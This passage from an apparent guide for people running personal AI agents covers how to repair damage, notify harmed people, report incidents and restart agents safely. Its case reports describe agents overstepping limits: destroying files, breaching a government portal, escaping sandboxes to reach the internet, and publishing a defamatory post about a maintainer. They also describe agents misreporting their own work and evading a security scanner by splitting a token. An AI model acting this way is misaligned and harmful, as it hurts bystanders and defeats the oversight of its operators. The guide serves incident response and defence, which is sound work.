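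The biggest gap in the evidence concerns lost data. Xiao and colleagues counted repairs in only 7 of the 25 categories of code incident, because they treated the others as unsuitable for repair. The excluded categories include deleting sensitive files and posting them online. In most of the 7, the agent could make the repair by removing something it had added, such as an untrusted package or a copied file, without needing an earlier version of anything. The perfect score of 122 is therefore no reason to expect that AIR would have recovered Davidov's photos.

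The agents in the benchmarks also had instructions to do risky things, and the developers knew the types of risk when they wrote the rules. Personal incidents are often less predictable. Few people would have written a rule in advance about a renaming command that deletes a photo folder. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rules, it proposed some impossible remedies, such as "restore deleted file".

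Some remedies also destroy evidence. In one example, the agent deletes a phishing email after opening it. An operator would need that email to check whether it contained hidden instructions, so a better rule would be to move it to a separate folder.

### Whether the agent should help with its own repair

The obvious reason to have the agent repair the damage is speed. If it moved 1,800 files under a dozen different rules, its session record shows where each one went, and it can list the reverse moves in a minute. A person might take all afternoon and make new mistakes. AIR's results support this when somebody has written down what the agent should do.

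The argument against having the agent repair the damage itself is that it still has the access it used to cause the damage, and it may still misunderstand the situation in the same way. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a 2025 case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each attempt to move a file into the missing folder then destroyed a file. When the user asked the agent to undo the moves, it searched for the files in a place that had never existed.

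Vanlightly concludes that an agent may be unable to repair damage for the same reason it caused the damage. AIR doesn't really address this objection, because its test agents mostly followed risky instructions and understood well enough what they had done. The Gemini agent's record listed its commands accurately but was wrong about their effects, so a repair based on that record would start from a mistaken account of the damage. An agent can also be wrong about the available remedies. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that no rollback was possible.

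Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built BackBench for *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. It is a set of 50 tasks in which an agent starts from a harmful state, such as a spreadsheet of employee data posted in a public chat channel, and has to recover. They report that agents without extra help performed poorly, with slow and unsafe fixes. Results improved when the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote ten plans and a separate model chose one before the agent acted. People preferred these recoveries to those of the unaided agent about 67 percent of the time.

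These ratings show which recovery people preferred, not how often the harm was repaired. The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, and that preference may be a poor guide when the hard part is finding unnoticed damage. Still, the design separates writing a plan from approving it, which an operator can do without special software.

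By default, the agent that caused the damage should not carry out the repair. It is defensible to let it help if all of the following are true:

- The operator has saved the records and knows enough about the cause to be confident that it won't affect the repair. If prompt injection is possible, the agent should not take part.
- The agent works in a new session, with read-only access to a copy of the damaged data.
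- It produces a list of steps or a script, which the operator reads before running. Someone who can't follow the script should ask a person who can.
- The script doesn't delete or overwrite anything. On a Mac or Linux machine, for example, `mv -n` refuses to replace an existing file.
- The operator tries it on a few files first and checks the result by other means.

The agent should never work on the only remaining copy of something, and it should not send corrections or arrange refunds on its own. A different model is less likely to repeat the same error, but it needs the same limits on access.

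In the Archive example, the operator could have a new session read the entries from 09:05 to 09:38 and write a script that moves the surviving files back to where they were. The script can't restore the lease, but she could search her email for an attached copy or ask the landlord for the other signed copy.

### Checking the restored state

The operator has to check a repair against a source that neither the agent nor the repair could have changed. The Gemini agent checked that it had moved the files by listing the original folder. It found no files there and concluded that the move had succeeded, but the folder would have looked the same if every file had been lost.

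Depending on the damage, suitable sources include an older backup, the storage service's activity log, a bank statement, and a colleague's copy of the same document. After restoring a customer database, for instance, an operator can compare the number of orders with the payment company's records. After restoring mail, it helps to check the folders, filters and unread marks as well as the number of messages.

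Counting files is a good first test but misses some errors. The Archive folder originally held 1,840 files. If the operator restores the 41 files with "copy" in their names, she will have 1,838 and know that two are still missing. The agent overwrote those two. If she replaces them with the wrong versions, the count will return to 1,840 even though the contents of those two files are wrong.

She therefore needs to compare contents too. If an independent copy exists, she can do this quickly with checksums. Otherwise she can open a random sample, but even if a few dozen sampled files are all in order, a folder of this size could still contain dozens of bad ones. So she should open every important document herself.

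The operator should leave the damaged version and the provider's deleted copies in place until these checks are complete. If the folder is synced or has a scheduled backup, the operator should check it again after the next sync or backup, because either could remove the restored files again.

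## Telling those affected and reporting the incident

After an incident, an operator may have to tell several people what happened. A notice to someone the agent harmed should help that person limit the damage. A notice required by law or contract must go to a particular recipient, often by a deadline. A report to a developer or a public incident database is usually voluntary and helps protect other people.

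| | Person harmed | Authority, employer, client or bank | Developer or incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to include | What the agent did to them, what is still exposed, what they can do, and how to reach the operator | The facts that the law or contract asks for | Versions, times, settings and the part of the record that shows the fault |
| When to send it | As soon as the operator knows enough to help them | By the deadline, even if some facts are missing | After containment, but before the provider's logs expire |
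| What to leave out | Other people's data | Guesses presented as findings | Secrets, and details that identify bystanders |

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026).

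In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent's post accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent had searched the internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. He had no way to find out whose computer it was running on, so he asked on his blog for the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted to know which model the agent used and what was in SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality.

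The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica also published quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. It later took the article down and admitted the error.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and apologised, according to The Decoder. They called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently, and manage its own scheduled jobs. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me", according to the statement that Shambaugh published. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online. When the agent reported the criticism,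 they told it only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack.

SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines were added.

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. As a result, no provider could supply a complete record.

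Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator's statement didn't settle the question, and one sentence in it, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is probably missing a "not". The session record would have been much better evidence.

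### What a harmed person needs

Shambaugh first needed someone to contact. An operator whose agent posts in public or writes to strangers should put a working contact address in the agent's profile before anything goes wrong. The address doesn't have to reveal the operator's name, but a person has to read the messages.

Shambaugh also needed the attack taken down, and an apology from the agent was not enough. But removing a post can conflict with keeping a record of it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. If a post exposes a home address or puts someone in danger, the operator should save a copy and remove the post immediately. Otherwise, it is worth quickly asking the person affected whether they would prefer the post to be deleted or corrected at the same web address.

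The operator should write a correction without the agent's help and post it wherever the agent posted or linked to the false claims, even if the original posts have been deleted. The correction should state which claims were false.

Finally, the person needs the part of the record that concerns them, including the agent's instructions at the time. They don't need the whole session, which may contain other people's messages. An operator in a similar position could write:

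> My AI agent published a post about you at 14:10 UTC today. I took the post down at 18:30 and saved a copy. I had not read it before it went online. I have no evidence for its claim that you rejected the agent's code out of prejudice. The agent is off. You can reach me at this address, and I can send you the agent's instructions and the log entries about you. Where would you like a correction to appear?

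### What not to claim too early

People may act on a notice, so one that wrongly reassures them can do further harm. For example, someone told that nobody saw their password, when somebody did, may not change it.

| Tempting claim | What would support it | What the operator can write meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody saw your data." | Complete access records from every service that held it | "I have found no sign of access in the agent's records. I am waiting for the storage service's log." |
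| "The agent did this on its own." | Its instructions, memory files and earlier messages | "I did not ask for this. I am checking what instructions it had." |
| "Someone hacked it." | Evidence of a break-in, or hidden instructions that match what the agent did | "I do not know the cause yet." |
| "All the copies are gone." | Confirmation from everyone who held one | "I deleted the post. Other people may have copies." |
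| "It won't happen again." | A change that the operator has tested | "The agent will stay off while I look into this." |

A provider's automatic warning doesn't establish the cause of an incident. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, not that the agent went against its instructions.

The operator should tell people about a known effect even if its cause is still uncertain. The operator can send what is certain now and the rest later, with the time on each message so that nobody relies on an old version.

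### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Emails the Australian government later released show how slowly people were told. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
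|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am (18 June in UTC) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

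The agency also notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI's delay was 83 days when measured in a single time zone. News reports give 84 days because they count from the UTC date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. If OpenAI had sent a short, provisional notice on 12 August, the Australian agency could have started checking 29 days earlier. An early notice can waste the recipient's time on a false alarm, and OpenAI had found the incident in a review of billions of runs, but the agency needed only four days to confirm the vulnerability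 after its staff read the email. The agency was relying on OpenAI to tell it, because the government's own systems had not detected the breach, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The email itself was fairly good. OpenAI described what the model had done, including creating a small test file on the server, and offered supporting evidence. It wrote that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient records, which is more careful than saying there was none.

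OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. An operator should therefore ask for a reply and, if the notice is urgent, also use a second channel such as a phone call. If no reply comes by the next day, it is best to assume that nobody has read the notice.

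### When a private operator has a duty to notify

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so an operator whose agent deletes family photos has no duty under it to notify a regulator. But in the Lindqvist case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice decided that this exemption didn't cover someone who had put other people's details on a public website. An agent's public post about a named person could fall outside the exemption for the same reason, although it is unsettled how far an operator is responsible for a post they neither requested nor read.

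The exemption also doesn't cover work. If a self-employed operator's agent leaks or destroys client records, the operator may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, weekends included. The operator doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the operator must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Accidental deletion counts as a breach even if nobody else saw the data. An operator who doesn't have all the details in time can send them in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so operators should check the current rule.

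**Employers and clients.** An employee whose personal agent accessed work data should tell the employer immediately, because any legal duty to notify a regulator usually falls on the employer. A freelancer who handles data on a client's behalf should tell the client immediately for the same reason. Contracts may set shorter deadlines than the law, such as 24 hours. Connecting the agent to the data may have broken a rule, which makes the conversation harder, but waiting will probably make it harder still.

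As of 2025, a bank customer in the United States generally had 60 days from the statement to report an error. Reporting a lost or stolen debit card within two business days limited the customer's liability to $50. In the EU and the UK, customers had to report an unauthorised or incorrect payment without undue delay and within 13 months. An operator who hopes to stop a payment should still call the bank on the first day.

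These rules don't make clear whether a payment by the customer's own agent is unauthorised. Under the US rules, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Those rules were designed for people, such as a relative who borrows a card, and how they apply to software is unsettled. US state laws on electronic transactions also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them, which may help a shop enforce a purchase. The operator should tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to pay, and describe what happened accurately, because reporting the payment as a stranger's fraud would be false and could undermine a valid claim.

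The best-known rulings on false statements by AI systems concern companies' chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court's reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the false answer hadn't believed it. Neither reason would clearly help the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun, which published its claims publicly and persuaded some readers. The law is unsettled on whether leaving such an agent unsupervised is negligent.

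The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this duty applies only to certain kinds of harm, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that causes none of them. A private person who merely runs an agent isn't normally a provider.

If the agent broke into a system or may have done something else illegal, the operator should get legal advice before writing a detailed account. The operator should send the system's owner a brief warning without waiting for that advice.

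### Reporting to a developer

A developer needs enough detail to find the fault. OpenClaw asks for the time, the operating system and OpenClaw version, the redacted session transcript, a short extract from the end of the log, and whether the Gateway was reachable from other machines. Ezell and colleagues also recommend including the exact model, the version of each tool, and links to archived copies of the tool's documentation, since the current pages may describe a newer version. For a hosted agent, the conversation ID is especially useful because it lets the provider find its own logs.

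Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Two of their distinctions also apply to accidents: the report should separate the tools the agent could use from those it did use, and how much it was set to do without approval from how much it actually did without approval. For example, an operator may have set an agent to ask before every deletion but clicked "always allow" an hour before the incident. If the report gave only the original setting, the developer would look for the wrong fault.

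The operator should say what they expected and what happened in the first two sentences of the report, then describe the trigger, the harmful tool call and its result. If the report describes a weakness that others could exploit, the operator should send it to the developer's private security contact, not post it on a public forum.

### Removing secrets without removing meaning

It is better to replace each secret or name with a label, and use the same label wherever that value appears, because deleting every sensitive line can make a report useless. The examples below include the lost lease from the invented Archive incident.

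| In the record | Redaction that hides the fault | Redaction that keeps it visible |
|---|---|---|
| The same email address in a web page and in the agent's next message | `[removed]` in both places | `[ADDRESS-1]` in both places |
| `Archive/2019/Lease signed copy.pdf` | `[file]` | `Archive/2019/[DOCUMENT-1] copy.pdf` |
| A command that contains a mail password | The whole command deleted | The command with `[MAIL-PASSWORD-1]` in place of the password |

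The repeated address label shows that the agent took the address from the web page. In the second example, the word "copy" has to stay because the deletion command matched it.

Times, tool names, error codes and the order of entries should normally stay in the redacted copy. If the operator cuts a passage, a note such as "14 entries about another task removed" prevents readers from mistaking the gap for missing evidence. User names in folder paths, keys in web addresses and notifications in screenshots are easy to overlook. Searching the finished file for each original secret and name finds most that were missed, but not those in images.

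Hidden instructions are an exception because their exact wording is the evidence. They should go in a separate text file with a clear warning, since the recipient may use an AI agent to read reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such agents to leak information.

### Reporting to an incident database

A public incident database helps researchers notice recurring incidents but is less useful for finding the cause of a particular one. Ezell and colleagues found that existing databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools.

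AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, a typical entry, gives the date (11 February 2026) and summarises the closed code request and the post, using hedges such as "allegedly". It lists MJ Rathbun, the agent, as the deployer because Shambaugh's account had not identified the operator. An operator who submits a report can fill such gaps by giving the model, the harness version and the level of supervision, even if they withhold their own name.

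These reports have no settled format. In September 2026 OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using broad categories instead of free text to protect privacy, but acknowledge that categories can be too coarse to show how incidents differ. For now, a short factual summary with the versions and dates is a reasonable compromise. The operator should ask anyone recognisable in the summary before submitting it, because a public entry may be hard to withdraw.

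## Deciding whether and how to run the agent again

Before switching an agent back on, the operator has to decide how much of its past it should keep.

| Choice | What the agent keeps | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the old session | The whole conversation, including any compaction summary, plus memory, settings and add-ons | The cause lay outside the agent, such as a faulty tool, and somebody has fixed it |
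| Restart with its memory | Memory, settings and add-ons, but not the conversation | The cause affected only one session, such as an ambiguous request or an instruction lost in compaction |
| Rebuild from known-good files | Only files from before the cause arose, on a fresh installation with new credentials | Prompt injection, a harmful add-on, or unexplained changes to memory or settings |
| Retire | Nothing | The task needs access whose misuse the operator couldn't repair, or nobody has time to supervise the agent |

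Resuming the old session is seldom worth the risk, because it still contains whatever misled the model. The operator can instead paste the few facts that matter into a new session. OpenClaw may resume interrupted work by itself, so an operator who decides against resuming has to make sure the old run can't restart.

Known-good files have to be older than the cause of the incident, which may be much older than the incident itself. If a web page planted an instruction in the agent's memory on 3 October and the agent acted on it on 20 October, restoring a backup from 19 October would bring the instruction back.

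In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its training, so it discarded three days of work and continued from an earlier checkpoint, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again. An operator who rebuilds an agent needs to make a change too, because a rebuild alone returns the agent to the state it was in before things went wrong. If the agent had more permission than its task required, the operator has to reduce it whichever option they choose.

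An operator can also retire one task instead of the whole agent, for instance by keeping the agent for research but permanently removing its access to mail. Retiring the whole agent includes revoking its credentials and deleting its scheduled jobs.

### When the cause is unknown

If the cause of the misbehavior is unknown, the agent should stay off until the operator has finished the inspection below. After that, the safest default is to rebuild the agent and start a new session with no scheduled jobs and access to only a copy of the data. Access to whatever the agent damaged should be restored last, if at all.

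Baude's case shows how little effort this can take. Nobody knows why his agent deleted the lecture notes, but he could give it a copy of the folder and ask for the page numbers again, so that another deletion would affect only the copy. He could then compare the result with the original and transfer the corrected files himself.

An owner who waits for a complete explanation before running the agent again may never get one. After its 2026 security-test incidents, Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning involved.

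The opposite mistake is to keep the agent running because nothing looks serious. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The decision probably looked better at the time than it does in hindsight, but OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The same rule would suit a personal agent.

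### What to inspect before the restart

The operator can do most of the inspection on the saved copy, with the Gateway off. On macOS or Linux, `diff -ru earlier-copy incident-copy` lists files that exist in only one folder and shows every changed line in text files. For databases, it reports only that they differ.

If the operator has no earlier copy, they can compare the current files with OpenClaw's backups of its settings file, the version history of a synced folder, or the default files from a fresh installation. Many differences will be harmless because the agent writes notes every day. The operator should be able to explain any new line that gives the agent an instruction or a permission.

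The operator should check pending and scheduled work first because it can start on its own. As of 24 October 2026, OpenClaw rescheduled overdue agent jobs at startup instead of running them immediately. However, it could rerun an interrupted one-off job, no matter how overdue it was, if the job hadn't begun delivering its result. The default job list hides disabled jobs. The operator may have agreed to some of the listed jobs and forgotten them, since OpenClaw's agent offers to turn repeated requests into schedules. The operator can read the jobs without starting the Gateway by opening a copy of the database in an SQLite viewer. The operator should also check HEARTBEAT.md and the computer's own scheduler.

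Suspicious lines in the memory and identity files, such as MEMORY.md and SOUL.md, include standing permissions ("she prefers not to be asked"), unfamiliar addresses and rules the operator didn't write. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't know when some lines of SOUL.md had appeared, and dated copies would have narrowed down the time. Neas recommends quarantining a false entry and replacing it with a corrected note that includes the evidence.

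OpenClaw's checklist tells operators to review recent changes to network exposure, Gateway authentication, message policies, elevated tools and plugins, and to rerun `openclaw security audit --deep`. This command tries to contact a running Gateway, so it should be run after the other checks but before the agent gets its new credentials. Adding `--fix` changes settings and file permissions, so it is best to read the findings first.

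An agent may still be able to delete things even if its audit is clean. In May 2026, OpenClaw allowed commands to run on the computer without approval by default, and described this as an intentional choice for personal use.

Add-ons are easier to reinstall from a trusted source than to compare line by line. An edited skill file can take effect on the agent's next turn, so the agent shouldn't be able to write to its own skills folder. The operator should also issue new credentials with the narrowest permissions that work, and look for unfamiliar senders in the files ending in `-allowFrom.json`.

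### Telling the agent never to do it again

The most common remedy is probably an instruction such as "Never delete anything without asking me." It is easy to add, it can describe the exact mistake, and models often follow it. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in a test where it had attacked a real company. Anthropic reports that the model went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

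Missing rules can also contribute to an incident. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute said the lack of explicit rules about internet use may have contributed.

An operator should also write the agent's limits as instructions, such as "Do not move mail to the trash", rather than as claims, such as "You can't delete mail", which may turn out to be untrue. Anthropic asks outside testers to do the same, writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's own incidents, the claim about internet access was false, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

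However, the model may no longer have the rule when it acts, as Yue believes happened with her agent. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI improved this through training, but a private operator can't retrain a model.

An agent can also break the rule to follow a conflicting instruction. OpenAI told a model to post its results for a public benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results through GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

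A model can also follow a rule while misunderstanding what it is doing. In the Archive example, a rule that allowed the agent to delete only duplicates wouldn't have saved the lease, because the agent treated the lease as a duplicate.

Neas doesn't consider an incident closed if the only fix is a prompt. This is too strict for a minor nuisance, such as an agent that leaves scratch files behind, but right for deletions, payments and messages to other people. The operator should still write a rule against the behaviour in a file that the harness loads in every session, and then limit the agent's access in case it ignores the rule. Checking each plan against a set of rules, as AIR does, is a stronger safeguard than a line in a memory file, but it still depends on a model's judgement.

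### Controls outside the model

A mail service that blocks deletions will do so even if the model has lost or misinterpreted its instructions. Each control of this kind still leaves some kinds of harm possible.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes through that account | The agent can pass on what it reads by another route |
| Approval before deletion | Deletions that the operator recognises and refuses | The agent can overwrite a file, or the request can hide its real effect |
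| Spending limit | Losses above the limit | Many small purchases, or a subscription that renews |
| Separate accounts | Access to the operator's own mail and files | Harm to other people, as in Shambaugh's case |
| Sandbox | Changes to the rest of the computer | Damage through any account or folder connected to the sandbox |

Read-only access is the best of these safeguards for tasks that need only suggestions, because it works even when nobody is watching the agent. A spending limit works best when the bank or card company enforces it, since the agent may be able to edit a limit in its own settings.

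An operator may also believe a control is on when it is off. OpenClaw's audit checks for sandbox settings that have no effect because sandbox mode is off, and for a restrictive tool profile that an individual agent's settings override. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

For OpenClaw, a reasonable starting point is the "hardened baseline" in its May 2026 documentation. The baseline blocks shell commands, file tools, automation and subagents. The operator then turns individual tools back on as needed.

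### How approval can fail

Asking the operator to approve a command helps only to the extent that they understand what it will do. In the Archive example, a prompt showing the deletion command would have shown the operator a pattern but not the names of the 41 files it matched. The approval also has to cover the command that could do harm, and Davidov's didn't cover the one that deleted the photos.

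A request to run `python tidy.py` doesn't show what the script does. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact request and, where possible, to one local script file. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to run the command. By OpenClaw's own account, this doesn't cover every way a program can load other code, so an approved script might still run something the operator never saw.

A series of acceptable requests can also add up to an unacceptable result. In one of OpenAI's internal cases, a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program reassemble them as it ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. A person approving each step separately could miss this too.

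Approving a list of effects is safer than approving a command. The agent, or preferably a separate script, first lists every file or message that would be affected, with a total. After approval, the script moves only those items to a holding folder. The owner of the lease would at least have had a chance to see its name on the list. This approach also means fewer prompts, so a tired operator is less likely to click "always allow".

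### A mail-sorting agent restored in stages

Suppose an operator asked her agent only for suggestions about her inbox, but it trashed mail, and the records suggest that an instruction was lost in compaction. She still wants the agent's help, so she restores the task in four stages.

| Stage | Permission | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | An exported copy of the whole mailbox in a sandbox, with no access to the account | Three sorting runs long enough to trigger compaction. The copy includes 50 messages she must keep and one with a harmless hidden instruction | The agent suggests deleting none of the 50, ignores the hidden instruction, and stops when she sends the stop phrase |
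| 2. Suggestions | Read-only access to the real mailbox | Daily suggestions for two weeks, and one attempt to trash a worthless message | The mail service refuses the attempt, and she finds no serious mistake in 300 suggestions |
| 3. Approved moves | Still read-only. A separate script moves messages she has approved to a folder called Review | A batch of 20, then one of 200 | Review contains exactly the approved messages, and she can move them back |
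| 4. Scheduled moves | Still read-only. The script accepts up to 50 messages a day without approval | One month, with a weekly check of Review | She finds nothing important in Review, and the script's count matches the mailbox |

The first stage uses the whole mailbox because Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small one. In the second stage, the attempt to trash a message tests the agent's permissions rather than the model's behavior, so if the agent declines to try, the operator should run the command herself with the agent's credential.

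The script runs under an account that the agent can't reach, and it only moves messages to Review. This separation is useful with Gmail because, as of 2025, the permission to move messages also let an app trash them and send mail. The agent never gets that permission, and the operator empties Review herself.

Passing the second stage doesn't show that the agent is reliable enough to delete mail. If 1 percent of its suggestions were seriously wrong, she would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of finding none of these mistakes in 300 suggestions. At that rate, 10,000 suggestions would include about 100 serious mistakes. The 5 percent figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent may make many at once, as with the 41 files in Archive.

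If a stage fails, the operator returns to the previous one and looks for the cause before trying again. A new model, a harness update or a new add-on is a reason to repeat the first stage. Microsoft also recommends monitoring for a period after each stage of a fix.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work

Both companies stopped work after incidents in 2026 and resumed it part by part. Much of the work involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

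| Incident | What the company paused | What it added | What stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Internal access to the model | Tests based on the failures, and a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions | Everything beyond limited internal use (20 July) |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Tool use in research systems, and some training for two weeks | Stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring | Some smaller experimental training runs (1 September) |
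| Anthropic, after its models reached real systems | Outside cybersecurity tests, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Blocking of escape attempts before they run, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | Some high-risk training environments (31 August) |
| OpenAI, after an agent reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Two independent network blocks and attacks on its own defences | Training of the model involved, and internet access during training |

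After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each research workload could resume. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions, which an operator might consider more serious, was a command to kill every process the model had permission to end on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

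OpenAI's September conditions for resuming training were more specific. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own defences. It also decided not to continue training the model involved. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, it planned a new training run instead.

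OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, its testing agents had escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. A test that finds serious problems is more convincing than one that finds none, but OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

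The September incident also showed why a stop mechanism needs testing. Monitoring flagged the breach after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and Mediafax.

An operator can't retrain a model or build monitors like these, but can write down the conditions for a restart in advance and restore tasks separately. The operator can also write a one-page safety case. Each claim in it, such as "the agent can't delete mail" or "I can stop it from my phone", needs a test before the restart.

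Switching to a newer model may help but can't replace these controls. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply outside a simulation, and the task was a cyberattack, which differs from personal-agent work such as sorting mail.

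### Preparing for the next incident

Most of the delays described in earlier sections came from things that an operator can arrange beforehand.

1. **Test a stop from the phone.** Ask the agent to run a harmless command that waits five minutes, such as `sleep 300` on a Mac or Linux machine. Send the stop phrase over mobile data, then check on the computer that the command has ended. Save the links for revoking the agent's access on the phone too, in case the stop fails.
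2. **Keep logs for longer.** Have the computer's own scheduler copy OpenClaw's runtime log to another location every few hours. Microsoft advises settling the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. For one person, keeping 30 days of logs on an encrypted disk is a reasonable compromise.
3. **Keep a backup that the agent can't reach.** A connected drive or synced folder doesn't qualify. A drive that stays unplugged between backups does, as does a backup service with a separate login and old versions that the agent's computer can't delete. Restore a few files from it every few months.
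4. **List the agent's access**, with the page where the operator can revoke each item. Update the list whenever the agent gets a new permission, and keep a copy on the phone or on paper.
5. **Rehearse once.** Put 20 worthless files in a test folder and have the agent delete them slowly, one at a time. Stop it halfway, revoke one credential, copy the records, find the tool calls and restore the files from the backup. Write down how long each step took and fix whichever one held up the rest.
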